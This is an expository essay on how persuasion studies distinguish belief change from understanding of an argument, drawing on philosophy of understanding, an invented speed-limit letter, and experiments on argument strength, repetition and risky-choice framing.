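# Telling belief change apart from understanding in studies of argument and persuasion

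## What agreement shows and what understanding an argument requires

Persuasion research studies how messages change what people believe. Psychologists, political scientists and science educators do this research, and recently researchers have also tested AI systems as persuaders. In the usual experiment, participants rate their agreement with a claim, read or hear a message about it, and then rate their agreement again. A control group gets no message, or one on another subject. If agreement rises more among the people who got the message than in the control group, the message changed some minds. The ratings do not show whether those people could explain the argument, apply it to another question or find its weak point.

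An invented case makes the difference easier to see. A town council is deciding whether to lower the speed limit on Mill Road, a street of houses, from 30 to 20 miles per hour. A traffic engineer writes to the local paper:

> The slower a car is going when it hits a pedestrian, the better the pedestrian's chance of surviving. If the council lowers the limit, drivers on Mill Road will slow down. The change will delay each driver by less than a minute, and a minute matters less than a life. So the council should lower the limit.

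Four people read the letter and rate the conclusion from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Reader | Rating | Understands the argument? | Reason given when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 6 | Yes | "Drivers will slow down, and people survive slower collisions." |
| Omar | 2 | Yes | "It only works if drivers obey the sign. On a wide, straight road they won't." |
| Petra | 6 | No | "She's an engineer, she must know." |
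| Colin | 2 | No | "The council is always picking on drivers." |

A researcher who has only the ratings cannot tell Ruth from Petra, or Omar from Colin. The ratings measure *agreement*, which is how strongly a person says they accept a claim. Measuring *belief change* does not distinguish them either. Belief change is the change in agreement, or in the answer chosen, from before a message to after it, compared with a control group where there is one. Suppose all four readers started at 4. Ruth and Petra have each moved up two points, and Omar and Colin have each moved down two. A control group lets the researcher subtract any drift that would have happened anyway, but Ruth's and Petra's changes would still be equal after the subtraction.

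The opposite mistake is also possible. Omar followed every step of the letter and identified its most doubtful premise, but on a scale of agreement he counts as a failure of the message. Experiments with AI chatbots that argue about politics mostly rely on agreement ratings. Science educators have long had a reason to score understanding separately from acceptance, their term for judging a theory true, since a student can know a theory well and still not accept it.

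### Understanding as a set of abilities

Asking readers whether they understood the letter isn't enough, because Petra might well sincerely say yes without having understood it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) credits the philosopher of science Henk de Regt with separating the feeling of understanding from understanding itself, and with arguing that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Conspiracy theories, for example, give some audiences a strong sense that everything fits. On most of the accounts in that entry, a person who understands something grasps how one thing depends on another, or how one statement supports another. A researcher who wants to know whether Petra has grasped such a connection has to get her to use it.

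In 2009 Alison Hills, a philosopher at Oxford, distinguished knowing why something is true from understanding why, and her distinction helps show what understanding an argument requires. Take the claim that plagiarism is wrong because it is a form of stealing. On Hills's view, to *know why* plagiarism is wrong, a person needs only to know that it is stealing and that this is the reason. To *understand why*, they must also be able to follow someone else's explanation, give one in their own words, draw the conclusion from the reason, and find the reason when given the conclusion. They must be able to do the same for cases that are similar but not identical. If a friend asks about handing in the same essay for two courses, a student who has only memorised the sentence about stealing will be stuck, while one who understands it will see that nobody has stolen anything and that if the practice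 is wrong, it must be wrong for some other reason.

On Hills's account, understanding why something is true requires believing that it is true. Omar does not believe that the council should lower the limit, so he cannot understand why it should, but he does understand the engineer's argument. A person *understands* an argument if they can state its premises and conclusion, say how they connect, apply the argument to new cases and say what would defeat it, whether or not they accept it. Nothing on Hills's list corresponds to the last of these abilities, which is needed here because an argument, unlike the correct explanation of a true fact, can fail.

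Philosophers disagree about whether a persuasive message, such as a letter to a newspaper, can give anyone such abilities. Allan Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, calls the two camps pessimists and optimists. Pessimists, Hills among them, hold that one person cannot pass understanding to another by testimony in the way they can pass on knowledge. If I tell you that the meeting is off, you know it, but an ability seems to need practice. Malfatti, in *On Understanding and Testimony*, compares this to learning to swim, where a pupil who follows the instructor's every word and trusts it blindly still has to practise in the water.

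Hazlett has two answers. First, the abilities are results of understanding, not parts of it. You can predict what a given policy would do because you understand why the climate is warming. Second, people do sometimes pick up an ability from words alone. A cook who is told to judge a steak by comparing its firmness with the muscle at the base of the thumb can do it at the first attempt. Hazlett also separates telling from explaining, since explanations often use comparisons and leave room for questions. Boyd sides with the optimists in *Testifying Understanding* (2015), arguing that testimony can pass on at least "easy understanding", which takes the particular listener little effort. In one of Boyd's examples, a baseball fan explains to a novice that a pitcher would deliberately let a dangerous batter walk to first base because the next batter is much weaker and the team in the field needs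 only one more out.

The optimists seem right about cases like the baseball one, because the listener already knows what an out is. Someone who did not know would not understand the explanation. Since one reader may understand a message that another can only repeat, an experimenter cannot tell from the message alone whether a reader has understood it.

### The objection that understanding is only knowledge

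Some philosophers think it is a mistake to contrast knowing with understanding. Paulina Sliwa argues in *Understanding and Knowing* (2015) that understanding why something happened is the same as knowing why it happened. An example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard poses a problem for this view. A parent tells a young child that a house burned down because of faulty wiring. Both now know that faulty wiring caused the fire, but only the parent seems to understand why the house burned.

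Sliwa replies that parent and child do not know the same things. The parent knows that frayed insulation can throw sparks and that an overheated cable can ignite the material next to it. On hearing the cause, the parent can also rule out arson, a forgotten candle and an electric heater left on, while the child can rule out much less. A child who has no idea what faulty wiring is does not even know that it caused the fire, only that something the grown-ups call "faulty wiring" did. On Sliwa's account, understanding better is knowing more, and it requires no special mental act of grasping. Sliwa adds that it sounds contradictory to say that Jane understands why a drug works but does not know why it works.

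Michele Palmira's *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding* responds to a later version of the view, from 2017, in which a person understands why something is so if they have *enough* knowledge of why it is so. How much they have depends on which possibilities they can recognise and exclude, and the context determines how much is enough. Palmira objects that this leads to a regress. To exclude the possibilities that matter in a context, a person must know something about that context. By the same theory, having enough of that knowledge requires excluding the possibilities that matter in a further context, and so on without end. Palmira also suggests that speakers ordinarily assume that knowing and understanding go together, and that this assumption, though false, is enough to make Sliwa's sentence about Jane sound wrong.

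The regress is less damaging than it looks, because an electrician thinks of frayed cables out of habit, without first needing a theory of which possibilities the context makes relevant. But a defender of Sliwa who says this has brought something like an ability back into the account. A better reply to the objection starts from arguments themselves. A reader could memorize, as one more fact, that the engineer's premises support the conclusion, and still have no idea what to say about a street where the cars are already slow. If that reader lacks some knowledge, it is knowledge that shows only when they have to work something out.

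The two sides would design similar tests. Questions such as "Could this have happened if the power had been off?" would test the parent's extra knowledge about sparks and insulation, and Hills would ask the same questions. Sullivan, in *Understanding: not know-how*, accepts that understanding includes abilities such as constructing explanations and answering questions, but holds that ordinary knowledge involves the same abilities. But if, as Sliwa holds, understanding grows as knowledge grows, Petra may have a little of it. A single pass mark would hide that, so it is better to test at several levels and report the result for each.

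### Five levels of test

Each item below is about the Mill Road letter.

| Level | Item | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | According to the engineer, what will drivers do if the council lowers the limit? | Slow down. |
| Reconstruction | In your own words, give the engineer's reasons and say how they lead to the conclusion. | A lower limit makes cars slower, slower cars kill fewer of the people they hit, and that is worth a minute of a driver's time. |
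| Transfer | Station Road also has a limit of 30, but speed humps already keep cars to about 18. Does the engineer's argument give the council a reason to lower the limit there to 20? | Hardly any. Drivers there would not slow down any further. |
| Broken step | "Slower collisions kill fewer pedestrians. Most residents of Mill Road want a lower limit. So a lower limit will save lives there." Does the conclusion follow? Why? | No. Nothing in it shows that drivers will slow down. |
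| Best objection | What is the strongest objection to the engineer's argument, and what evidence would help to settle it? | Drivers may ignore a new sign. Measure speeds on a similar street before and after a change. |

*Recall* is remembering what a message said, which is possible without seeing how its parts connect. Petra could get this item right by remembering one sentence. Even so, researchers cannot assume that people will recall what they read. *Measuring university students' ability to recognize argument structures and fallacies* (2023) cites experiments by Britt and colleagues in which students rated their agreement with short arguments and then immediately had to recall the claim. About a quarter could not accurately state the claim they had just rated. This figure needs some care because readers remembered the general theme better than the exact predicate, such as whether a country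 "should intervene" or "is right to intervene".

*Reconstruction* is setting out an argument's premises, inference and conclusion in one's own words. A reader can list the engineer's sentences from memory without saying that the lower limit matters because it slows cars down, so a marker should give credit for the inference as well as for the premises and conclusion. In an easier version, the reader is given the parts. In the 2023 study, 323 students sorted the five statements of an argument into the claim, the statements that support it and the rebuttal that limits it. This task is quick to score, but it shows only that a student can recognise a structure someone else has laid out.

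A fluent reader can also paraphrase the whole letter and still recommend a lower limit for Station Road, because the lesson they took from it was that lower limits save lives. *Transfer* is using an argument correctly on a question the message did not discuss. The Station Road item tests transfer because the slogan and the argument lead to different answers. If the new street were just like Mill Road, Petra could answer correctly by repeating the engineer's conclusion.

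A reader who passes the transfer item may still miss a missing step. The broken version keeps a conclusion that many readers already like, and people tend to judge arguments by their conclusions. The 2023 paper reports earlier work with first-semester psychology students in which 44% of judgements were intuitive and only 12% rested on whether the reasons were relevant and sufficient. Students taking the paper's own test therefore had to justify each verdict briefly, which also makes lucky guesses easier to spot. The results give a reason to plant more than one kind of fault, because skill at spotting irrelevant or circular reasons formed a separate dimension from skill at spotting invalid logic and overgeneralisation. The broken Mill Road item contains an irrelevant reason, so a good score on it is little evidence that the same reader would catch a sweeping conclusion drawn from two examples.

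A reader who finds the planted gap may still have no objection to the original letter, which has no such gap. The best objection has to dispute the truth of a premise or raise something the engineer left out, such as traffic moving to a side street with a school on it. That takes some knowledge of roads, and a reader who has it can succeed at this level without succeeding at the earlier ones. A town planner, for example, might produce Omar's objection after barely glancing at the letter. It therefore helps to give the transfer and objection items to some people who have not read the argument. Their scores show how much of a reader's success comes from prior knowledge.

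### Deference and framing

Petra moved two points because an engineer wrote the letter. This is *deference*, adopting a conclusion because of who asserts it rather than because of the reasons given. Hazlett lists three marks of taking someone's word for something. The belief depends on the speaker seeming credible, the believer may send anyone who asks for evidence to the speaker, and the believer may blame the speaker if the belief turns out false. None of these is present when an argument has persuaded someone, even if the argument came from another person.

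A researcher could test how far the ratings depend on credibility by telling readers that the letter's author is no engineer and has never studied traffic, then asking for their ratings again. Petra's rating should fall back. Ruth's may fall a little too, because she has no figures of her own on whether drivers obey new signs and took that premise on trust. Hazlett makes a similar point about explanations, that a person can come to understand something from another's account and still rely on that person's credibility for part of it. So a reader can defer to a speaker about one premise and still have a good understanding of how the argument works. The researcher would still need the test items to find out what each reader understood.

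A *framing effect* is a change in judgement that comes from how someone describes a matter, or which aspect they stress, while the facts stay the same. Suppose the engineer had added a forecast for collisions at the lower speed. "Ninety-five in a hundred pedestrians will survive" and "five in a hundred will die" give the same information. If readers of one sentence end up keener on the new limit than readers of the other, the difference comes from the wording, because both groups have the same premises. The wording of the rating question can have the same effect, so a researcher might credit the letter with a change that came from the questionnaire.

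None of this makes Petra foolish. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* points out, much of what anyone knows about history, science or politics comes from other people. Deferring well also takes some skill, since the listener has to work out what the speaker means and judge whether the speaker is reliable and sincere. Someone with no training in traffic will probably be right about how drivers behave more often by trusting a traffic engineer than by working it out alone.

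Deferring to others is more disputed on moral questions. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, discusses why trusting another person's word on a moral matter seems odd or even wrong to some people. One possible reason is that people should use their own moral understanding instead. A blog post, *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013), accepts that testimony gives at best knowledge and not understanding, but argues that this doesn't make relying on it bad, or show that anyone would understand more by ignoring a reliable adviser. Petra's case involves both a factual question and a moral one. The engineer's training bears on whether drivers will slow down, but gives her no special authority on whether a minute of a driver's time matters less than a life, though few people would need an expert for that. A study that finds deference shows where a belief came from, but the belief may still be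 true and the trust well placed.

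## Laboratory persuasion experiments that also tested comprehension

For an argument to change someone's mind, they presumably have to take it in first. The psychologist William McGuire built this idea into a model of persuasion in 1968. *Reception*, in the model, covers paying attention to a message and comprehending it, and *yielding* is accepting what one has received. The chance that a message changes a person's opinion is the product of the two:

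P(opinion change) = P(reception) × P(yielding, given reception)

Because the two chances are multiplied, anything that raises one and lowers the other can leave agreement unchanged. Suppose three groups of 100 people read the engineer's letter about Mill Road, and the groups differ in how much they know about traffic.

| Knowledge of traffic | Readers who take the letter in | Share of those who accept it | Readers who change their minds |
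|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 40 | 60% | 24 |
| Some | 60 | 45% | 27 |
| A lot | 80 | 30% | 24 |

The experts follow the letter more easily, but they can also think of more objections. Wood (1982), in *The retrieval of attitude relevant information from memory*, gives the same reason why a message may hardly move people who can recall many relevant beliefs and experiences. In the table, expertise doubles reception and halves yielding, so the two effects cancel exactly. A researcher who compared only how often novices and experts agreed with the letter would conclude that knowing about traffic makes no difference. A comprehension test would show that experts were twice as likely to understand the letter. People with intermediate expertise change their minds most often, and McGuire expected a similar pattern for traits such as intelligence.

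Petra, who raised her rating because an engineer wrote the letter, is harder to fit into the model. She did not take in the argument, so her chance of reception was zero and her rating should not have changed. The model could explain the change if receiving the conclusion counted as reception, but then someone could receive a message without understanding any of the reasons in it.

### Yielding to arguments and yielding to conclusions

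Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, distinguished yielding to a message's arguments from yielding to its overall conclusion. A reader who processes a message *systematically* works through the arguments and accepts the conclusion if they seem good. The speaker's expertise or charm can affect this reader only by changing how they take in or judge the arguments. A reader who processes it *heuristically* judges the conclusion by a simple rule, such as "people generally agree with people they like", without working through the arguments. This saves effort, and Chaiken expected people to do it when little depended on their being right.

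To test this, Chaiken recruited 207 undergraduates at the University of Massachusetts and analysed data from 183. Each read an interview in which a university administrator argued either that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night or that the university should switch to a trimester system. In some transcripts the administrator called undergraduates responsible and mature, and in others irresponsible and immature. The administrator gave either six arguments or two. Chaiken also told the students they would return to discuss an assigned topic in a group. Some then read about that topic, and the rest read about the other one.

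The students marked their agreement on a 15-point scale. Chaiken measured opinion change against the average rating from students who had read about the other topic.

| Average opinion change, in points | Likable, six arguments | Likable, two arguments | Unlikable, six arguments | Unlikable, two arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected to discuss this topic | 2.79 | 2.20 | 3.28 | 0.48 |
| Expected to discuss the other topic | 3.16 | 1.98 | 1.41 | 0.95 |

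Students who expected to discuss the topic changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the administrator's likability made no reliable difference to them. For the other students, likability mattered and the number of arguments made no reliable difference. Chaiken had predicted both results. But the two groups did not differ significantly from each other in either effect. That comparison is the important test, because an effect can reach statistical significance in one group and miss it in another while being much the same size in both. If involvement had no influence on the effect of argument number, chance alone would produce a difference this large about a quarter of the time, and the same was true for likability.

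The comprehension results are more informative. Students wrote down the administrator's position and every argument they could remember, and two raters checked each one for accuracy. All but four students got the position right, but most could not recall all the arguments for it. Those who had read six arguments recalled 2.81 on average, and those who had read two recalled 1.56. Students who expected a discussion recalled somewhat more than those who didn't, averaging 2.40 arguments against 1.98. They also spent longer reading, and when Chaiken gave everyone three minutes to list their thoughts, they tended to write more about the message and less about the administrator.

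Chaiken found that the administrator's likable manner changed students' opinions but had little effect on their recall or reading time. If likability had worked by making students read more attentively, they should have remembered more from the likable administrator. The results are consistent with students yielding directly to the conclusion, but liking may not have been the cause. Students also rated the likable administrator as more expert and more trustworthy, and among those with little at stake, perceived expertise predicted opinion change while attractiveness did not. These students may have been deferring to someone who seemed to know the subject.

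About ten days later, a caller posing as a campus pollster asked the students for their opinions again. Opinion change held fairly steady among those who had expected a discussion. Among the less involved students who had read a message from the likable administrator, it dropped from 2.59 points to 1.65. Chaiken proposed that people who accept a conclusion because of what the speaker said have more thoughts of their own to support it afterwards.

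Chaiken's other experiment, with 80 students at the University of Toronto, gave clearer evidence that involvement matters. An administrator argued for a trimester system, which the university would adopt either in 1981, soon enough to affect the students, or in 1985. Students whom the change would not affect moved 4.68 points after one argument from a likable administrator and only 2.18 after five from an unlikable one. Those whom it would affect moved 2.78 points after the first message and 3.73 after the second. That gap was too small to be reliable, but this time the effect of the messages differed significantly between the two groups. Chaiken asked these students to recall only the administrator's position, not the arguments, so this experiment tested comprehension less well than the other one.

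### Comparing strong with weak arguments

A reader can be impressed that a case has six points in its favour without thinking about any of them. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) lists the number of arguments among its "peripheral cues", features that can change an attitude without the reader examining the reasons. The model contrasts this peripheral route with a central route, on which people carefully consider the merits of what they read. Which route someone takes depends on their motivation and ability, and ability depends partly on how comprehensible the message is.

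Petty and Cacioppo's method gives some readers strong arguments for a conclusion and others weak arguments for the same conclusion. If the strong arguments produce more agreement, something in their content must have made a difference. If both groups agree equally, the readers were probably not weighing the content.

The usual topic is a proposal that students must pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject to graduate. One strong argument is that, in a study at Duke University, grades rose by 31% after such an exam was introduced, compared with 8% at similar universities without one. A weak argument is that the exam would make students more anxious. In a 1981 experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, which Macmillan's *Systematic and Heuristic Persuasion* summarises, argument strength affected students who had a motive to analyse the arguments, and it made no difference to them whether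 the speaker was a Princeton professor or a high school student. Students without that motive responded to the speaker's status rather than to argument strength.

Petty and Cacioppo decided which arguments were strong by asking people in advance to think about each message. They called a message strong if the resulting thoughts were mostly favourable and weak if they were mostly unfavourable. The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe objected in 1990 that this makes the main finding true by definition. If strong arguments are the ones people like when they think about them, it follows that they persuade thoughtful people. If an experiment failed to show the effect, the researchers could always say that their arguments had not really been strong.

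*A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* (2002) offers a partial reply. Two judges assessed the 18 standard arguments about the exam using a checklist from argumentation theory, asking, for example, whether a claimed effect might have another cause. Their answers were unfavourable 3% of the time for the strong arguments and 25% of the time for the weak ones. The strong arguments were therefore better by a standard that doesn't depend on readers' reactions.

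The strong arguments make claims that are more likely to be true, but they also describe more attractive consequences. A reader could prefer them because higher starting salaries sound nicer than more anxiety, without asking whether the exam would lead to either. The same paper reports an experiment designed to separate these two differences, in which 60 students at the University of Nijmegen read about a similar exam. Every version described the same benefits, but some used worse reasoning. One of these cited a 34% rise in grades at a university that had introduced the exam but had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period.

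Students who read the worse reasoning were no less favourable to the exam, even when they expected to have to take it themselves. With only 15 students in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The small sample does not so easily explain the thoughts they listed, since only 2 of the 302 were about the flaws in the reasoning. Some students may have noticed a flaw and not written it down, but the results give little reason to think that the students would have passed the broken-step test from the previous section.

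A difference in how much strong and weak arguments persuade readers can therefore show that readers noticed what an argument promised, but not whether they saw how the evidence was meant to support it.

### Repeating an argument

People tend to rate statements as truer when they have seen them before, even though repetition adds no evidence. Psychologists call this the illusion of truth. In a 1977 experiment, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino found the effect even for false statements, such as one that gave 1947 as the founding year of the People's Republic of China.

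Moons, Mackie and Garcia-Marques (2009), in *The Impact of Repetition-Induced Familiarity on Agreement With Weak and Strong Arguments*, tested whether repeating arguments affects agreement with them. They showed 39 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, either weak or strong arguments for a comprehensive exam, displaying each argument for six seconds. The students then rated these arguments and some new ones from 1 to 7. Half of the students believed their own university was considering the exam, and half believed a distant one was.

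When the exam was at the distant university, students agreed more with arguments they had already seen (4.57 versus 3.78), whether the arguments were weak or strong. When it was at their own university, repetition raised agreement with strong arguments from 4.32 to 5.17 but did not raise agreement with weak ones (3.34 when new, 3.20 when repeated). Moons and colleagues concluded that repetition always makes an argument feel more acceptable, but that people who think about a weak argument see its faults, which cancels the effect.

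One result in the same experiment doesn't fit that account well. The students with nothing at stake still rated strong arguments well above weak ones (5.01 to 3.34), a slightly bigger gap than among the students who had a reason to think. By the usual logic of the method, they were weighing the content too.

A further experiment, with 52 students, came out closer to the theory. Everyone read both weak and strong arguments, and this let Moons and colleagues estimate two quantities for each person. *C* stands for controlled processing, meaning judgement based on an argument's content, and *F* for the pull of familiarity when that judgement is absent. They assumed that a person agrees with a strong argument either through C or, failing that, through F, and agrees with a weak one only through F:

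Agreement with strong arguments = C + F(1 − C)

Agreement with weak arguments = F(1 − C)

C is the proportion of strong arguments a person agrees with minus the proportion of weak ones, and F is the proportion of weak ones divided by 1 − C. Someone who agrees with 80% of the strong arguments and 40% of the weak ones has a C of 0.40 and an F of 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.67. On average, C was 0.16 for students who thought the exam would not affect them and 0.32 for those who thought it would. Repetition raised F from 0.56 to 0.67 but did not change C.

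C is not a score for understanding, because a student who disliked the exam and rejected every argument for it would get a C of zero, however well they understood the arguments. Moons and colleagues recognised part of this problem, which is that a person might think hard and still disagree with the pretest about which arguments were weak. In their last experiment, 83 students therefore sorted 60 arguments into ones they agreed with and ones they didn't, then judged them again after a minute's break. Students with little at stake gave favourable judgements to 28% of the arguments they had first rejected, compared with 17% among the others. This is good evidence that repetition can weaken a person's own earlier judgement. But C now measured how consistent students were with their own first judgements, and someone can consistently misunderstand an argument. None of the three experiments asked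 students to explain an argument.

### Making a message harder to follow

If reception matters as much as McGuire thought, a hard-to-understand message should persuade fewer people, unless the difficulty also makes readers more willing to yield. *Changing minds* (1997) reports an experiment that compared easy and hard arguments for and against two American policies of the 1990s, the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) and health care reform, and measured people's opinions three times. Arguments against the policies worked especially well. The easy ones were the most persuasive on health care, as McGuire's model would suggest, but the hard ones were the most persuasive on NAFTA.

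People may have taken a difficult argument about trade as a sign that its author knew the subject. Or the hard arguments about NAFTA may have contained better reasons, and enough people understood them. The first explanation predicts that opinions changed mainly among people who could not reconstruct the argument, and the second that they changed mainly among people who could. Opinion ratings alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

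Argument strength makes less difference to agreement when the arguments are hard to follow. Readers who struggled with every sentence can therefore give the same pattern of ratings as readers who skimmed, even though those who struggled might have weighed the arguments carefully if the wording had been simpler.

### Why recall predicts attitude poorly

Researchers usually can't infer how far a message persuaded people from how much of it they remember. In 1968 the psychologist Anthony Greenwald suggested that this is because people are persuaded mostly by their own thoughts in response to a message. Ruth and Omar could both recite the engineer's letter, but they ended up with opposite opinions because Ruth's thoughts while reading it were favourable and Omar's were critical. *Audience Involvement in Advertising* (Greenwald and Leavitt, 1984) accordingly treats comprehension and elaboration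 as separate levels of involvement with a message, with elaboration the higher.

Chaiken's first experiment fits this account. Among students who expected to discuss the topic, the number of arguments recalled correlated with opinion change at 0.26, so recall accounted for about 7% of the variation. Favourable thoughts about the message (0.41) and unfavourable ones (−0.32) correlated more strongly with opinion change. Among the less involved students, recall was almost uncorrelated with opinion change (0.06).

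Listed thoughts have an advantage over recall in predicting opinion that has nothing to do with persuasion, because someone who writes "the economic advantages appeal to me" has more or less given their opinion already. Chaiken's students also listed their thoughts after rating their agreement, so some of those thoughts may have been justifications for their ratings. In *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo’s ‘Strong’ And ‘Weak’*, students listed their thoughts first, and the balance of favourable over unfavourable ones correlated with attitude at 0.59. These students almost never mentioned the flaws in the reasoning, so a person's thoughts can predict their opinion well and still show very little understanding of the argument.

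People's prior knowledge affects what they can think in response to a message. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, found that readers who could recall relevant beliefs and experiences responded to the quality of the arguments, but message length made little difference to them.

*Processing and Representation of Arguments in One-Sided Texts About Disputed Topics* (Wolfe, Tanner and Taylor, 2013) reviews experiments in which people recalled arguments for their own side slightly better than arguments against it, though this advantage did not always appear. One proposed explanation for the small difference is that people put extra effort into arguments they dislike in order to refute them. Wolfe and colleagues also ran an experiment that used a more demanding test than recall. Students read a one-sided text,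 then a neutral one, and wrote a summary of the neutral text. Those who said they held their beliefs because of evidence wrote more neutral summaries than those who said they held them for emotional reasons. Which side the students believed made little difference to how neutral their summaries were.

Recall does predict attitude in some circumstances. Carpenter gave 360 people strong or weak arguments that were easy or difficult to understand, and instructed them so that some formed an opinion while reading and others formed one afterwards from memory. Recall was substantially related to attitude only in the people who relied on memory. Someone who forms an opinion while reading can keep it and forget the arguments, so a poor score on a later recall test does not show that the person never understood the arguments.

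## The same choice described in two ways

Chaiken varied who was speaking, and Petty and Cacioppo varied the strength of the arguments. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, varied only how the same facts were described. They asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people. The students chose between two programs for fighting it, one with a certain result and the other a gamble. One group of 152 read about the people each program would save, and another of 155 read about the people who would die.

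| Version | Certain program | Gamble: 1/3 probability | Gamble: 2/3 probability | Chose the certain program | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | "200 people will be saved" | "600 people will be saved" | "no people will be saved" | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths | "400 people will die" | "nobody will die" | "600 people will die" | 22% | 78% |

Both rows describe the same two programs. If 200 of the 600 people live, the other 400 die. The gamble saves either everyone or no one, and on average it saves as many people as the certain program:

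1/3 × 600 + 2/3 × 0 = 200

It is reasonable to prefer either program. A cautious person might want to be sure of saving 200 people, and someone else might refuse to give up on the other 400. But a person who understands that the two versions are equivalent has no reason to pick the certain program in one and the gamble in the other, so the problem can be used to test for that understanding. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

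Each student read only one version, so no student contradicted themselves. But if the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 50 in every 100 students (72 minus 22) would have picked the certain program in the first version and the gamble in the second. The results do not show which students these were. Tversky and Kahneman asked only for a choice, so the results also do not show how many students could have said what would happen to the other 400 people.

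### How the wording could change the choice

Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with *prospect theory*, their account of how people make risky choices. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and each further life gained or lost counts for a little less than the one before. Suppose, for simplicity, that the size of a gain or loss is the square root of the number of lives saved or lost. Saving 200 people for certain is then a gain of √200, or about 14.1, while a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth a third of √600, or about 8.2, so people prefer the certain program. When the outcomes are described as deaths, 400 certain deaths are a loss of √400, or 20, while a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths counts as two-thirds of √600, or about 16.3, so people prefer the gamble. On this account, a student could follow all the arithmetic in the problem and still choose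 differently under the two descriptions, because "saved" suggests a starting point at which everyone dies and "die" suggests one at which nobody does.

In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) compares this account with several others. According to one of them, fuzzy-trace theory, people mostly use the gist of what they read. Saving some people sounds better than saving some or none, and letting some people die sounds worse than letting some or none die. Readers who choose this way make little use of the numbers, even if they could repeat them.

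The framing effect typically disappears when researchers leave out the part of the gamble in which nobody is saved, or the part in which nobody dies, even though the arithmetic stays the same. This finding fits the gist account better than it fits prospect theory. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts it because readers no longer have a "none" to compare with "some". Prospect theory does not specify what readers should infer about the missing part.

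### Reading "200" as "at least 200"

Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, argues that the two versions are equivalent only if readers take every number as exact. In everyday language, a number often means "at least that many". If a teacher says students need 40 marks to pass, nobody thinks a student with 41 has failed. Someone who reads "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" has a good reason to choose the certain program, which might save more people than the gamble does on average. Someone who reads "400 people will die" as "at least 400" has a good reason to avoid that program. Neither reader has misunderstood the text, although they haven't read it as Tversky and Kahneman intended.

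The problem's wording allows this reading. Kühberger (2023) points out in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* that the problem describes only half of the certain program's result but both halves of the gamble's. However, the problem's introduction tells readers to treat the figures as exact scientific estimates.

Mandel describes an experiment in which participants faced a similar choice about 600 people in a war-torn region and then said how they had read the number in the certain option. Among the participants, 64% had read it as "at least", 30% as "exactly" and 6% as "at most". The framing effect appeared only among those who had read it as "at least". Mandel asked about the reading after the choice, so some participants may have picked whichever reading made their choice look sensible. Stronger evidence comes from a version in which Mandel also stated what would happen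 to the rest, for instance by writing that 200 people would be saved and 400 would not. The framing effect disappeared, and only 24% read the number as "at least".

Another way to rule out that reading is to add the word "exactly". Mandel tried this with about 38 people for each version. With the original wording, 58% chose the certain program when they read about lives saved and 26% when they read about deaths. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%. The gap halved, but in samples this small the reduction could easily have been due to chance. In *Exactly*, Simmons and Nelson (2013) repeated the test with about 98 people for each version and found a strong framing effect even with "exactly" added. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had used the word for years in a classroom version. Among his 250 students in the latest two years, 63% chose the certain program in one version and 25% in the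 other.

"Exactly 200 people will be saved" still does not mention the 400 who will die. Most earlier experiments that described both options in full had found no framing effect. A 2024 experiment by DeKay and Dou did find one, but that comparison involved only 97 people. DeKay then ran a larger version with 1,697 American adults, planning for 480 of them to read complete descriptions. Each person made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire, always in terms of gains or always in terms of losses. The framing effect persisted even when both options were described in full. Completing the descriptions changes people's choices so much that the ambiguity of "200" probably explains part of the original result, but it can't explain an effect among people who read complete descriptions.

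### A replication in 47 countries

The original reversal also appears in samples much larger than the first few hundred students. The Many Labs project tested it, along with 12 other psychological effects, on 6,344 people in 36 samples and published the results as *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014). *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* (Rachev, Han and colleagues, 2021) analysed answers from 88,181 people in 47 countries who took an online survey between March and May 2020. The problem asked them to imagine the disease in their own country.

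The odds of choosing the certain program were about 3.5 times as high when people read about lives saved as when they read about deaths, which is roughly the ratio if 65% choose it in the first case and 35% in the second. In 1981 the ratio was about 9, so the original study seems to have overestimated the effect. The 2020 effect was still somewhat larger than the one in the Many Labs data (0.69 standard deviations against 0.60), and it varied between countries. The survey recruited people through social media, and nearly three-quarters of respondents were women, so the average may not hold for whole populations.

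Nearly 7,000 people said they recognised the problem. The framing effect was smaller among them but still substantial. Evidently, people can remember that psychologists use a puzzle without working out that its two versions match. But the survey kept the incomplete description of the program with the certain outcome, so it doesn't help determine how many people read "200" as a minimum.

### Stressing different considerations

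The disease problem uses *equivalence framing*, in which two descriptions state the same facts. In *emphasis framing*, two messages stress different considerations, and both may be true. *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) separates these two meanings of "framing effect" and examines whether such effects show that citizens are incompetent, as many social scientists had concluded.

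Suppose that after the engineer's letter about Mill Road, a bus company writes to the same paper to say that at 20 miles per hour the morning bus will miss its connection with the train. People who read only this letter will probably like the lower limit less than people who read only the engineer's. The two groups can differ even if nobody has misunderstood anything. A reader who had never thought about the bus has learned something, and one who already knew about the problem may now give it more weight.

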